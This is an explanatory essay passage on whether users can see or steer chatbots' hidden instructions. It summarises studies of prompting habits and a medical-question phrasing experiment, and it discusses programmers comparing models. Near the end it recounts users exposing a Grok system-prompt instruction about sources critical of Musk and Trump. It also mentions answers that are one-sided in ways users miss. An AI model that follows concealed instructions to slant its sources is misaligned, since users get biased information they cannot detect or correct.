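Knowing that a chatbot may have hidden instructions does not let a user read or change them. Users can still ask for sources, request the opposing case or tell the chatbot to challenge their assumptions, but few do. *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025) studied American adults who used ChatGPT to research subjects such as vaccines and immigration. It looked for eight techniques, including asking for references and giving the chatbot a role to play.

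The researchers report that 19.1% of the 937 participants used at least one technique. Among the 747 who supplied a conversation the researchers could analyse, the share was 24%. Just 7% asked for references. People with more education and people who leaned towards the Democrats used more techniques. The data are from November 2024, and habits may have changed since then.

More recent users of Claude seem more demanding, though they are not a typical group. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations from January 2026, each with several exchanges. Users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in 30% of these. They questioned its reasoning in 15.8%, and did so less often when it had produced something such as a document or an app. Some may have checked the work elsewhere, where Anthropic could not see it.

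Skilled phrasing may now matter little for getting a correct answer to a clear question. In *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026) had one model rewrite medical exam questions in the style of different users and another answer them. The second model got 82.4% right when the wording imitated someone with low literacy and 83.4% when the question came with expert instructions to reason carefully. The rewritten questions kept all the medical facts, so real patients may do worse because they can leave out an important symptom.

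Phrasing questions better also does little to correct a slant the user hasn't noticed. For example, a clear question about pensions can get an answer that is clear and accurate but one-sided.

Programming skill gives people more control over the AI systems they use. Someone who can write a short program can put the same question to several models, or pose as users with different politics and compare the answers. Developers and people who run their own models can also set a model's instructions. These options take time as well as skill. A programmer who uses an ordinary chatbot on her phone has no more control over its instructions than other users do.

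When someone with these skills finds a problem and makes it public, other people can benefit too. After users exposed Grok's instruction about sources critical of Musk and Trump, xAI removed it for everyone, including people who had never heard of a system prompt.
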